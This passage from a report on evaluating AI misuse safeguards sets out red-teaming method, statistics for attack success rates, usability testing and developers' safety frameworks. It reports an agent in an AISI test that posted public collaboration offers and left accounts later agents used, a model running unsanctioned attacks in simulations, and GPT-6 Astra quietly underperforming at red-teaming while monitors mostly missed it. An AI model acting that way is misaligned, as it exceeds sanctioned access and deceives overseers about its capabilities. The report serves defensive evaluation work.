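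The incident also made the test's results less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Their runs were therefore not independent, so a success rate calculated from all 122 runs could be misleading. Testers need to isolate runs from each other as well as from the outside world.

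AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a test internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It covers tests of models' cyber abilities where the models can run code or use tools, passwords or networks, or where testers have weakened the safeguards. The agency advises organisations to work out before testing how an agent could misuse its access. It also recommends giving agents few permissions and short-lived passwords that staff can quickly revoke, and having staff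 rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards to control the risk.

That advice applies well beyond cyber tests. Testers should assume that a model will use any access they give it, and set limits that hold even if it ignores its instructions. They can often keep most of the realism by copying what the task needs into a closed environment. For example, they can install the software an agent needs beforehand instead of giving it open internet access. To test whether the example assistant would compile a profile of a family, the company could invent a family, put its details on private web pages, and restrict the search tool to those pages. A search of the real web could collect details about people who never agreed to take part.

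## Testing whether safeguards withstand deliberate misuse

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to misuse a system while its safeguards are on. Under Practice 4.2 of AI 800-1, a red team does this testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* presents five principles as a step-by-step plan. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies them to a hypothetical developer. The developer first specifies whom the safeguards must stop, and from doing what. It then describes the safeguards, tests them, and argues from the results that the remaining risk is low enough. Without the first step, a finding that the safeguards held means little, because safeguards that stop a teenager may not stop a criminal group.

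### Matching the red team to a real attacker

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving the red team a clearly defined task and a way to measure success. Testers of the example assistant could try to make it write a message from an invented bank that a fraud investigator thinks customers would believe. "Make it do something bad" would be too vague. A stand-in task like this should be no harder than the real misuse, including any difficulty that the safeguards add. If the assistant blocks messages that ask for a password and the task requires one, testers might fail even though a fraudster could ask the victim for something else.

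Testers also need the skills of the people they stand in for. Someone good at defeating filters may write a message that no bank customer would believe, so the company also needs people who know fraud. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and drops those who do much worse than the rest. It also runs a public bounty programme, which pays outsiders for getting past the safeguards and brings in a wider range of attacks.

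An employee who owns shares in the company may gain from an early release, and so has a reason not to look hard for weaknesses in the safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' example, contractors own no shares and receive a flat wage plus a bonus for success. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests waiving the terms of service and legal liability for testers, who may otherwise hold back for fear of losing an account or being sued.

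Criminals have more time than red teams, so the institute suggests making the testers' task easier in other ways, such as dividing it into parts or giving them more access. The company behind the example assistant could tell its testers how the screening works, which a fraudster would have to find out by trial and error. If the testers still fail, that is better evidence that the safeguards work than a failure by testers who had a week and no help.

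Testers should have at least as much information about the system as an attacker could get, and the company should record what the testers did not know. It should also find the lowest level of access, from an ordinary account to direct control of the model's weights, at which testers can get past the safeguards. Some information useful to attackers will appear only after release, when people start publishing ways around them, so the company should estimate how soon it would hear of a new method and how quickly it could respond.

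### Testing three versions

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing the model without safeguards, the model with safeguards, and the finished product. Comparing the three shows what each set of safeguards contributes. Suppose testers get a usable bank message in 90 percent of attempts from the bare model, 30 percent from the model with refusal training, and 3 percent from the finished product. Refusal training accounts for the drop from 90 to 30 percent, and the company's own screening and limits account for the drop from 30 to 3 percent.

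If the bare model had succeeded in only 4 percent of attempts, the assistant's 3 percent success rate would mostly reflect the model's poor writing. The rate could then jump when the supplier improved the model, even if the safeguards stayed the same. Tools such as web search can also make the finished product easier to misuse than the model alone.

A company that bought its model may not have access to a version without safeguards. It can ask for the supplier's own test results or for a version with fewer safeguards, which the institute suggests developers consider offering to vetted outside researchers.

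Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses, and their results become more erratic. Clymer and colleagues would therefore leave the accounts open, tell testers when the system would have closed one, and add a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team would estimate the length of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts would then adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods that criminals might use but testers cannot.

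### Four measures

The most common measure is called the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because the figure is usually the share of goals that testers reached in at least one attempt, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The paper examines a study that reported 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for a rival. The study had sampled 392 answers per goal with its own method and picked the most promising, but had taken only one answer per goal with the rival.

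Repeating a request can be a powerful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each, with a setting that makes answers more varied. The model gave at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study that tried the same requests once each had reported 31 percent. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of tries.

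Evaluators can measure effort to first success in hours, attempts or money. Clymer and colleagues draw a curve for each tester, relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. This lets them convert a test result into an estimate of risk. Suppose a task takes a person 10 days with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards adds 20 days. After 30 days, that person has the same chance of success as after 10 days with the unprotected model. Experts then estimate how many people would persist for 30 days. The curve also shows whether later successes take less effort, which matters because a trick that takes a week to find but then works on every request is much worse than one that works once.

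The third measure is how useful the answer is. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). A message that sounds like it came from a bank but never asks the customer to do anything would score close to 0, even though the assistant did not refuse.

The fourth measure is the share of honest requests that the system refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of model safety, explains that a model that refused everything would rank first if only refusals of harmful requests counted. The index therefore also counts answers to harmless requests of the same kind, but it gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests because it covers very serious harms.

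The legitimate requests have to resemble the harmful ones, or the measure will be uninformative. For the bank scenario, the company could use notices that bank staff need to write and suspicious texts that customers paste in. Real requests are best where they exist. For example, Scale Labs studied refusals of legitimate security work using 2,390 interactions from a student competition in defending computer networks.

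### Scoring the request and the answer separately

The same message can be harmless or criminal depending on what the user asked for. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how their company, Scale AI, handles this when it tests whether AI models will help with cyberattacks. Graders first rate the request without seeing the answer, because a harmless answer would make the request look innocent and a dangerous one would make it look malicious.

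Graders rate how much closer the model's answer brought the user to causing harm by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets a working program only has to find a target, while one who gets an explanation also has to write the program. Graders score the whole conversation because several partial answers can add up to a working tool.

Together, the two ratings determine how serious a finding is. If the model supplies a working program that scans for weaknesses, the finding has medium severity when the user asked to check their own code and critical severity when the user named a target. Scoring only the answer would treat the two cases alike. Scoring only the topic would be worse, since a model could then do well only by refusing everyone who asks about network security. Under Scale's rules, refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. Testers write four versions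 of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 such human-written prompts to six models. An automatic grader counted an answer as a violation if it was geared toward an attack and specific enough to act on. A model with downloadable weights did worst, producing violations on 44 percent of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed under 16 percent, and the best two stayed under 1 percent.

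The gap between 44 percent and 1 percent is too large for the method alone to explain, but a figure under 1 percent does not show that a persistent attacker would fail. Each prompt was a single message, so nobody followed up after a refusal. The prompts cover 160 combinations of eight kinds of attack and 20 ways of persuading a model. If Scale AI spread the prompts evenly, each combination had about a dozen, many of which probably succeed or fail together. The company also sells red-teaming, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need expert testers.

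### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 percent, each attempt would fail with probability 0.99, and all 300 would fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A higher rate would make 300 failures even less likely. The company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no more than about 1 percent.

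Medical researchers use the same reasoning when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. They call it the rule of three, because dividing 3 by the number of patients gives the upper limit on the side effect's rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. A company that wants more certainty must accept a higher limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for calculating it. At 99 percent confidence, the limit for 300 attempts is about 1.5 percent.

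A safeguard that lets 1 percent of attempts succeed gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for lower success rates, along with the number of attempts a red team would need to make without a single success to establish each rate.

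| True success rate per attempt | Chance of success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries | Clean attempts needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 30,000 |

To show that someone who makes 100 attempts has at most a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the company would need about 30,000 test attempts without a success. That is too many for people to make by hand, and attempts generated by programs tend to resemble each other. It may be easier to stop anyone from making 100 attempts, for example by reviewing an account after its fifth blocked request. The company would then have to test that limit too.

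### Why real attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one doesn't affect the others. Similar prompts break the second assumption. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten ideas, each worded 30 ways, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The red team then has only ten independent results. If all ten failed, the true success rate could be as high as 26 percent at the same level of confidence.

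An attacker who adapts can learn from each refusal and change the next request, so the chance of success may rise with every try. Once a trick works, the attacker can repeat it or tell others. The 63 percent figure may therefore be much too low for a skilled attacker. A fixed list of prompts cannot measure this because the prompts stay the same whatever the system answers, so testers have to be free to respond to those answers.

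Success rates also differ between requests, and an average doesn't show this. Two systems could each average 1 percent over 100 harmful requests, but in the first every request has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, while in the second one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do. Someone who needs a particular answer and asks for it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting it from the first system. With the second, the chance is only 1 percent if the request they need is equally likely to be any of the 100. Someone who would be satisfied with any of the answers, and tries each request once, is certain to get one from the second system.

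Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to predict how often repeated attempts will succeed. They try each request 100 times, estimate how success rates are distributed across requests, and calculate the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against one model, an attack that was less successful than another on the first try was more successful by the fifteenth.

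This method is a cheap way to estimate the effect of persistence, and a company with a small budget should consider it. But it treats repeated tries at one request as independent, so it predicts the results of a program that keeps repeating the same kind of attack, not those of a person who learns from each refusal.

### A test plan for bank fraud

The company behind the example assistant could fit its plan for the bank fraud scenario on one page. All the numbers are invented.

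| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a small group of fraudsters get believable messages in a bank's name, and how many in a month? |
| Attacker | Persuasive people with little technical skill, plenty of time and some money for extra accounts |
| Red team | Six outsiders who own no shares in the company: two former bank fraud investigators, two specialists in defeating safeguards and two advertising copywriters |
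| Access and information | Ordinary accounts, money to open more, everything public about the assistant, and a description of its screening to make up for limited time |
| Protection | Written permission from the company and the model's supplier; an invented bank; no tester sends a message to anyone |
| Stage one | Each tester writes 50 requests, each based on a different idea. Each of the 300 requests goes once to the model with fewer safeguards (if the supplier agrees), once to the model as sold and once to the finished assistant |
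| Stage two | Each tester has 40 hours over four weeks to get as many different messages as possible from the finished assistant. Each account the system would have closed costs the tester three hours |
| Honest requests | 500 requests, half for genuine bank notices and half asking whether a suspicious message is real |
| Grading | Two bank fraud specialists, who do not know which version wrote a message, judge whether customers would believe it. A third settles disagreements. In stage two they grade a random sample |
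| Pass mark for the finished assistant | At most 8 believable messages in stage one, at most 1,000 for any tester in stage two, and at most 5 refusals of honest requests |
| If it fails | Repair the weakness, then test again with new requests and some new testers |
| Next test | After any change to the model, tools, instructions or limits, and at least every six months |

Each part of the pass mark needs a reason. If eight of 300 independent attempts succeed, the true success rate could be as high as about 5 percent. The company can tolerate that for bank messages because a fraudster can also copy a real one. The limit of 1,000 comes from the earlier calculation of marginal risk, in which an offender without the assistant sends that many messages a month. If the assistant refuses five of 500 honest users, it could be turning away up to about 2 percent of such users overall. For nude images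 of classmates, where one success can do lasting harm, the company should allow no successes and make many more attempts.

The company should sign and date the pass mark before the first attempt. If it waits until testers have obtained nine believable messages, someone will probably argue that one of them wasn't believable enough to count. The AI Act likewise requires providers of high-risk systems to set their test thresholds in advance, but developers' own policies are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's framework mentioned "a high overall recall rate", meaning that safeguards should catch most harmful requests, but set no number.

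After the test, the company should record the red team's goal, its members, and the time and access they had, along with the results. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also asks for the testers' interpretation of the outcome. If the testers say they were close to a breakthrough when their time ran out, a reviewer should know that before accepting that the safeguards passed.

### How safeguard tests go wrong

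A red team can fail to get past a safeguard because the safeguard is strong or because the team is weak. If the team's first successes come only near the end of the test, that suggests it would have found more with more time. The company can also check the team by giving it an older version of the system with a known flaw. If the testers miss the flaw, their failure against the new version is poor evidence that its safeguards work. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly argues that before accepting that a drug caused no harm, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

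A company that uses an AI model to attack its safeguards should also have people attack the same system and compare the results, because the model may hold back. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed at red-teaming and other safety research, and that its monitors mostly failed to detect this.

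As in capability tests, a model may do well on a public set of prompts because it saw them in training, so testers should also write new prompts and check whether the model does worse on them. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe does not train its safeguards on the red team's requests, except through routine repairs that it would also make after release. Training on those requests might produce safeguards that stop only these testers.

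Some public prompts are not harmful. One of the 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues examined asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about political activities. Answering harmless prompts is sensible, but it raises a model's attack success rate. Testers can identify such prompts by having several people judge beforehand whether answering each one would be wrong.

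Automatic graders can make safeguards look much worse than they are. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that one such grader had marked as harmful and agreed in only 1,437 cases. Four other graders did little better than chance on average on a balanced selection of these answers. Results were especially misleading for attacks that make thousands of attempts, because each attempt gives the grader another chance to make a mistake.

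Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

Measured rate = (share of real successes the grader catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

If 1 percent of attempts actually succeed, and the grader flags 90 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures, the measured success rate is 0.9 + 4.95, or nearly 6 percent. Most of the flagged answers are actually failures, so people should check every one.

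Graders can also miss real harm. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. If a grader misses half of all successful attacks and flags none in 300 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2 percent, compared with 1 percent if the grader were perfect. People therefore need to check a sample of the unflagged answers too.

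A test result applies only to the version that the red team attacked. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises repeating the exercise after adding safeguards in response to a risk, since a fix may fail or create another way to misuse the system. If a company buys its model, the supplier may also change it. The company should record the exact version it tested and compare that with the version its customers are using. It can also rerun a small, private set of attacks every week, and run a full test if the number that succeed rises sharply.

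Safeguards can weaken even if the product stays the same, because far more people attack it after release than before. Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep the red team working and let it use tricks found online or bought on black markets. They also simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a developer that could respond within a month had enough time. That schedule suits a weapon that takes months to make, but fraudsters can use a new trick within hours. The company behind the example assistant would therefore need to be able to switch off the affected feature the same day.

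## Testing how ordinary users misapply a system

A red team looks for answers that the assistant should not give, but an ordinary user can come to harm even when every answer is acceptable. Suppose someone tells the example assistant that their chest has felt tight since dinner. They leave out the ache in their left arm because it seems unrelated, read a sensible reply about heartburn and go to bed. Nobody has bypassed a safeguard, and a grader who read the conversation would probably find nothing to flag. A skilled tester would probably miss the problem too, because someone who knows the signs of a heart attack would mention the arm.

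Red teams are likely to miss a travel agent who passes on the assistant's visa rules without checking them, or a teenager who confides only in the assistant. To learn how such users behave, the company has to watch people like them use the system. Makers of medical devices already do this, and most of their procedure works for a chatbot too.

### Use error and abnormal use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a use error in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) as something a user does, or fails to do, that the manufacturer did not expect and that leads to a result the user did not expect. The result must be at least potentially harmful, and a device fault must not be its only cause.

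IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices (IEC, 2020), counts use errors as part of normal use. Abnormal use, such as sabotage or recklessness, is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and is also "beyond any further reasonable means" of control through user interface design. Manufacturers can use the standard's process to identify abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce its risks.

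Manufacturers may still be responsible for those risks. The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, explains that IEC 62366-1 covers only a "good user" who forgets things or misunderstands the device, while ISO 14971 also covers a "bad user" who knowingly ignores the instructions. Its example is a patient who shares a single-use lancet with relatives, which is abnormal use outside the scope of IEC 62366-1 but foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971.

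Under IEC's definition, a company can't dismiss a behaviour as abnormal use if a reasonable change to its AI product's interface would reduce the risk. A travel agent who skips the visa check does so deliberately, but this isn't abnormal use if the official page is several clicks away and the company could display it beside the answer.

### How a usability test works

The FDA considers the likelihood of use errors very difficult to determine, and finds that many errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. This is a good reason not to rely on a list of scenarios written in a meeting, especially since the AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse covers the results of "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour".

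Under the FDA's procedure, the manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if someone did them wrongly or not at all. It defines success for each task before the test. It then recruits at least 15 people from outside the company for each group of users. Adults and children count as distinct groups, as do professionals and laypeople.

Participants use the final design in realistic conditions, including distractions if real users would face them. Nobody coaches them or asks them to think aloud, since either would change how they behave. They can consult the instructions if real users could, but nobody tells them to. If real users would be trained, participants get the same training and then take a break before the test, because people forget what they have learned.

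Observers record use errors, signs of confusion and close calls, in which someone makes a potentially harmful mistake but recovers in time. Interviewers then ask neutral, open-ended questions about what happened. Interviews alone are not enough, because people often don't notice their own errors. The manufacturer traces each serious problem to the part of the design that caused it, changes that part and tests again.

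In one of the FDA's invented examples, three test participants start to purge an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. Afterwards, they and two participants who made no mistake say the on-screen options confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the retest. A promise to improve the manual or the training would not have been enough without new data showing that the changes worked.

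The minimum of 15 comes partly from a study of 60 people using a piece of software. Samples of 15 found at least 90 percent of the known problems, while some samples of five found only 55 percent. But a small group will usually miss a rare problem. If 1 user in 100 makes a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 participants will make it is only about 14 percent.

The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision updated the definitions but did not fundamentally change what the agency expects of these tests.

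### The Oxford study of medical advice

The best evidence that AI developers need such tests comes from a trial led by the University of Oxford and reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The trial used ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

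The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each person handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

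| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using models were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and about as good at choosing what to do. People in all groups tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message described only part of the problem, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66 to 73 percent of the time, much less often than when they had the full scenario. Many users then left the correct suggestion out of their final answer.

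Users also had trouble judging which suggestions to trust. About 34 percent of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39 percent of those participants listed in their answers, so participants chose only slightly better than at random. Two seem to have trusted a model partly because they thought of it as human-like, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But over-reliance was only part of the problem, because participants also discarded correct suggestions. A notice telling them to trust the assistant less might have led them to do so more often.

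Some failures came from the models themselves. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then, so the study's figures do not describe current assistants. A newer model might ask about symptoms the user left out, which would address the first loss of information, but only a test with people can show how much that helps. Participants were also imagining an illness, and real pain or fear might make someone more or less careful.

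For the example assistant, choosing what to do matters more than naming the condition, and the gap between models and people was smaller for that choice. Working alone, the models chose the best response only 56 percent of the time, so better communication would not have been enough. The control group did no better than the others, so the trial provides no evidence that using a model made these decisions worse overall.

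The finding most likely to last is the gap between people's results and the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 percent. The company can therefore learn little from a supplier's exam score about what its own users will do. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in their trial of computer-based biology tasks.

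### A test for the chest pain scenario

The company behind the example assistant could run a small version of this study in about two weeks. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Do people with symptoms of a heart attack seek emergency help after using the assistant? |
| Users | 60 people who do not work for the company: 20 adults under 65, 20 aged 65 or over, and 20 who speak the assistant's language as a second language |
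| Tasks | Three in random order: serious chest pain with an ache in the arm, a sore muscle after moving furniture, and planning a dinner |
| Instructions | "Use the assistant as you would at home, then tell us what you would do next." Nobody mentions safety or helps with the wording |
| Symptoms | Participants hear a recording in everyday language with some irrelevant details, so they have to decide what to type |
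| Correct response | Three doctors agree on it for both medical tasks before the test |
| Record | Each conversation and decision, any symptom left out, and any close call, such as deciding to wait and then rereading the answer |
| Pass mark | Nobody decides to wait at home with the serious symptoms, and at most 6 of the 60 seek emergency care for the sore muscle |
| If it fails | Trace each error to the design, change it and test again with new participants |
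| Afterwards | A nurse explains the right response to every participant, so that nobody goes home believing bad advice |

The test includes the sore muscle because an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would pass a test of chest pain alone. It includes the dinner to make it harder for participants to guess what the test is about.

The company sets its own pass mark. The FDA treats these tests as mainly qualitative and does not judge them by numerical criteria, because their purpose is to find and fix the causes of problems. But the FDA also reviews many manufacturers' reasoning before a device goes on sale. The company may have no such reviewer, so it still needs to set a number in advance.

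Even if none of the 60 waits at home, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, by the rule of three. If the assistant passes, the company can therefore release it but should keep monitoring it, because the test wouldn't show that the danger is rare.

The same error can call for different design changes, depending on why people make it. If people leave out the arm, the assistant could ask about warning signs before it suggests a cause. If they read only the first two lines, the emergency advice has to be in those lines. If they saw the advice and ignored it because the assistant recommends a doctor for everything, the company should cut the needless warnings. The FDA gives a similar example of a user who ignores a genuine overheating warning because the device has given so many false ones.

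### Skipped checks, children and dependence

To test whether people skip a required check, the company has to plant a mistake. Travel agents could use the assistant to answer 20 customers' questions within a time limit, with an out-of-date visa rule in one of its answers. Observers would count how many agents open the official page and how many pass on the error. The other 19 answers should be correct, because agents who expect a trick will check everything. The company should run the test some weeks after any training.

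Testing under-age use requires separate participants, because the FDA regards children and adults as different populations. If the company sets a minimum age, it could ask teenagers below that age to try to open an account, with their own and their parents' consent. A child who enters a false date of birth does so deliberately, but this misuse is easy to foresee. The company could also check whether teenagers understand that the assistant is not a person and whether they can find its crisis contacts. It should not recreate a crisis, because doing so could harm the participants.

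Dependence develops over weeks, so an hour in a test room will not reveal it. The FDA recommends testing in actual use when a simulation is inadequate, but warns that observing people at home is difficult and that their reports may be incomplete or inaccurate. To study cases like the lonely teenager's, the company could survey consenting users regularly for several months and compare their answers with how often and how late at night they use the assistant. Even then, it could not easily tell whether the assistant made people lonelier or lonely people used it more.

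### What simulated users can replace

A company can also have a language model play the user, which costs far less than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues tried this with 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people. Their results also varied much less, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the best response either every time or never. How well the simulated patients did in a scenario only weakly predicted how well people chose a response, and did not predict whether people named a relevant condition.

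*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

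Simulators also represent some people worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent completed 50.6 percent of online shopping tasks for Americans who speak Standard American English, but 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results with simulated users were also further from the results with African American Vernacular English speakers. Switching simulators changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

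An average can hide these errors. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks from six levels of difficulty, so the simulated users' average was 50 percent, close to the 45.2 percent for Americans overall. But on tasks where simulated users succeeded 60 percent of the time, people succeeded only 39 percent of the time. On the hardest tasks, people succeeded 31 percent of the time and simulated users never did. Part of this last gap may be due to chance, because the researchers classed a task as hardest if simulated users had failed it five times in a row.

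Simulated users are still useful for rehearsing a test and for comparing versions of a product. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) cites research in which simulated users detected usability improvements between versions of an interface. The company behind the example assistant could run several hundred simulated conversations after every update to check that the emergency advice still appears, and save its human participants for major changes. It could also tell the simulated patients to leave out the ache in the arm. But somebody has to think of that omission first, so the company still needs to watch real people to find others.

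## How developers and deployers apply the guidance to language models

The leading developers of language models describe their work on misuse in three kinds of document. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. A system card, published with a new model, reports the test results and the decision to release it. A misuse report describes accounts that the company has closed. Outsiders can sometimes use these documents together to trace one kind of misuse from the company's forecast to what actually happened.

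Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the quality of 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them scores from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

### Anthropic and biological weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It uses two scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. In CB-2, the model replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Both scenarios specify an actor, the model's contribution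 and a harm, but neither includes a probability or a number of deaths.

Many of the tests used an earlier version of the model without refusal training. The table compares some results with the levels Anthropic had decided to treat as notable.

| Test | Result | Notable level |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the average for experts |
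| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' screening | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10, by at least one method |

Anthropic also had experts work through scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved them meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Because there were so few experts, their comments are more informative than their scores. The experts found that the model's plans were optimistic and some of its figures were guesses. Users who didn't know how to challenge the model missed errors that others caught, and carried them forward. A novice may therefore gain less from the model than its high scores on virology questions suggest.

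Anthropic tested for CB-2 with a stand-in task, because having a team develop a weapon would have been unsafe. Five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and a language model expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

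This result could be evidence that the model replaces scarce expertise, at least on this kind of task. Anthropic still decided that the model falls short of CB-2, because it rarely has original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Five teams are too few to settle the question, and Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty.

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and released it in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has classifiers that block dangerous biology and hacking requests. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic also kept the previous model's extra limits on biology research, although it did not think CB-2 required them. It judges the remaining risk from known weapons to be low but not negligible. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes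 the same arrangement for the models that followed in November.

Safeguards against misuse also burden honest users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sends users of the earlier Fable 5 to an older, weaker model. Fable users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

The cases of risky biological research in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report confirm that some people try to use AI models for such research. But the report came out in the same month as this model, so the cases probably involved earlier models and are little evidence of whether the forecast for this one was right.

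Anyone reviewing the decision should also check whether the threshold has changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. The update may be justified, but a reviewer should ask whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

### OpenAI and influence campaigns

An influence campaign tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI has foreseen for years that people could use its models for this, and has published reports on such misuse since 2024. In April 2025 it removed persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets conditions for releasing models with dangerous abilities. It said it would address the problem through rules for the model, limits on political use and investigations of accounts. Under that version of the framework,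 a model's score on a persuasion test could not by itself delay a release, so the main evidence about this misuse comes from accounts that OpenAI has caught.

Refusals prevent some misuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports about a much wider effort. A refusal by one model may not stop a campaign, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model.

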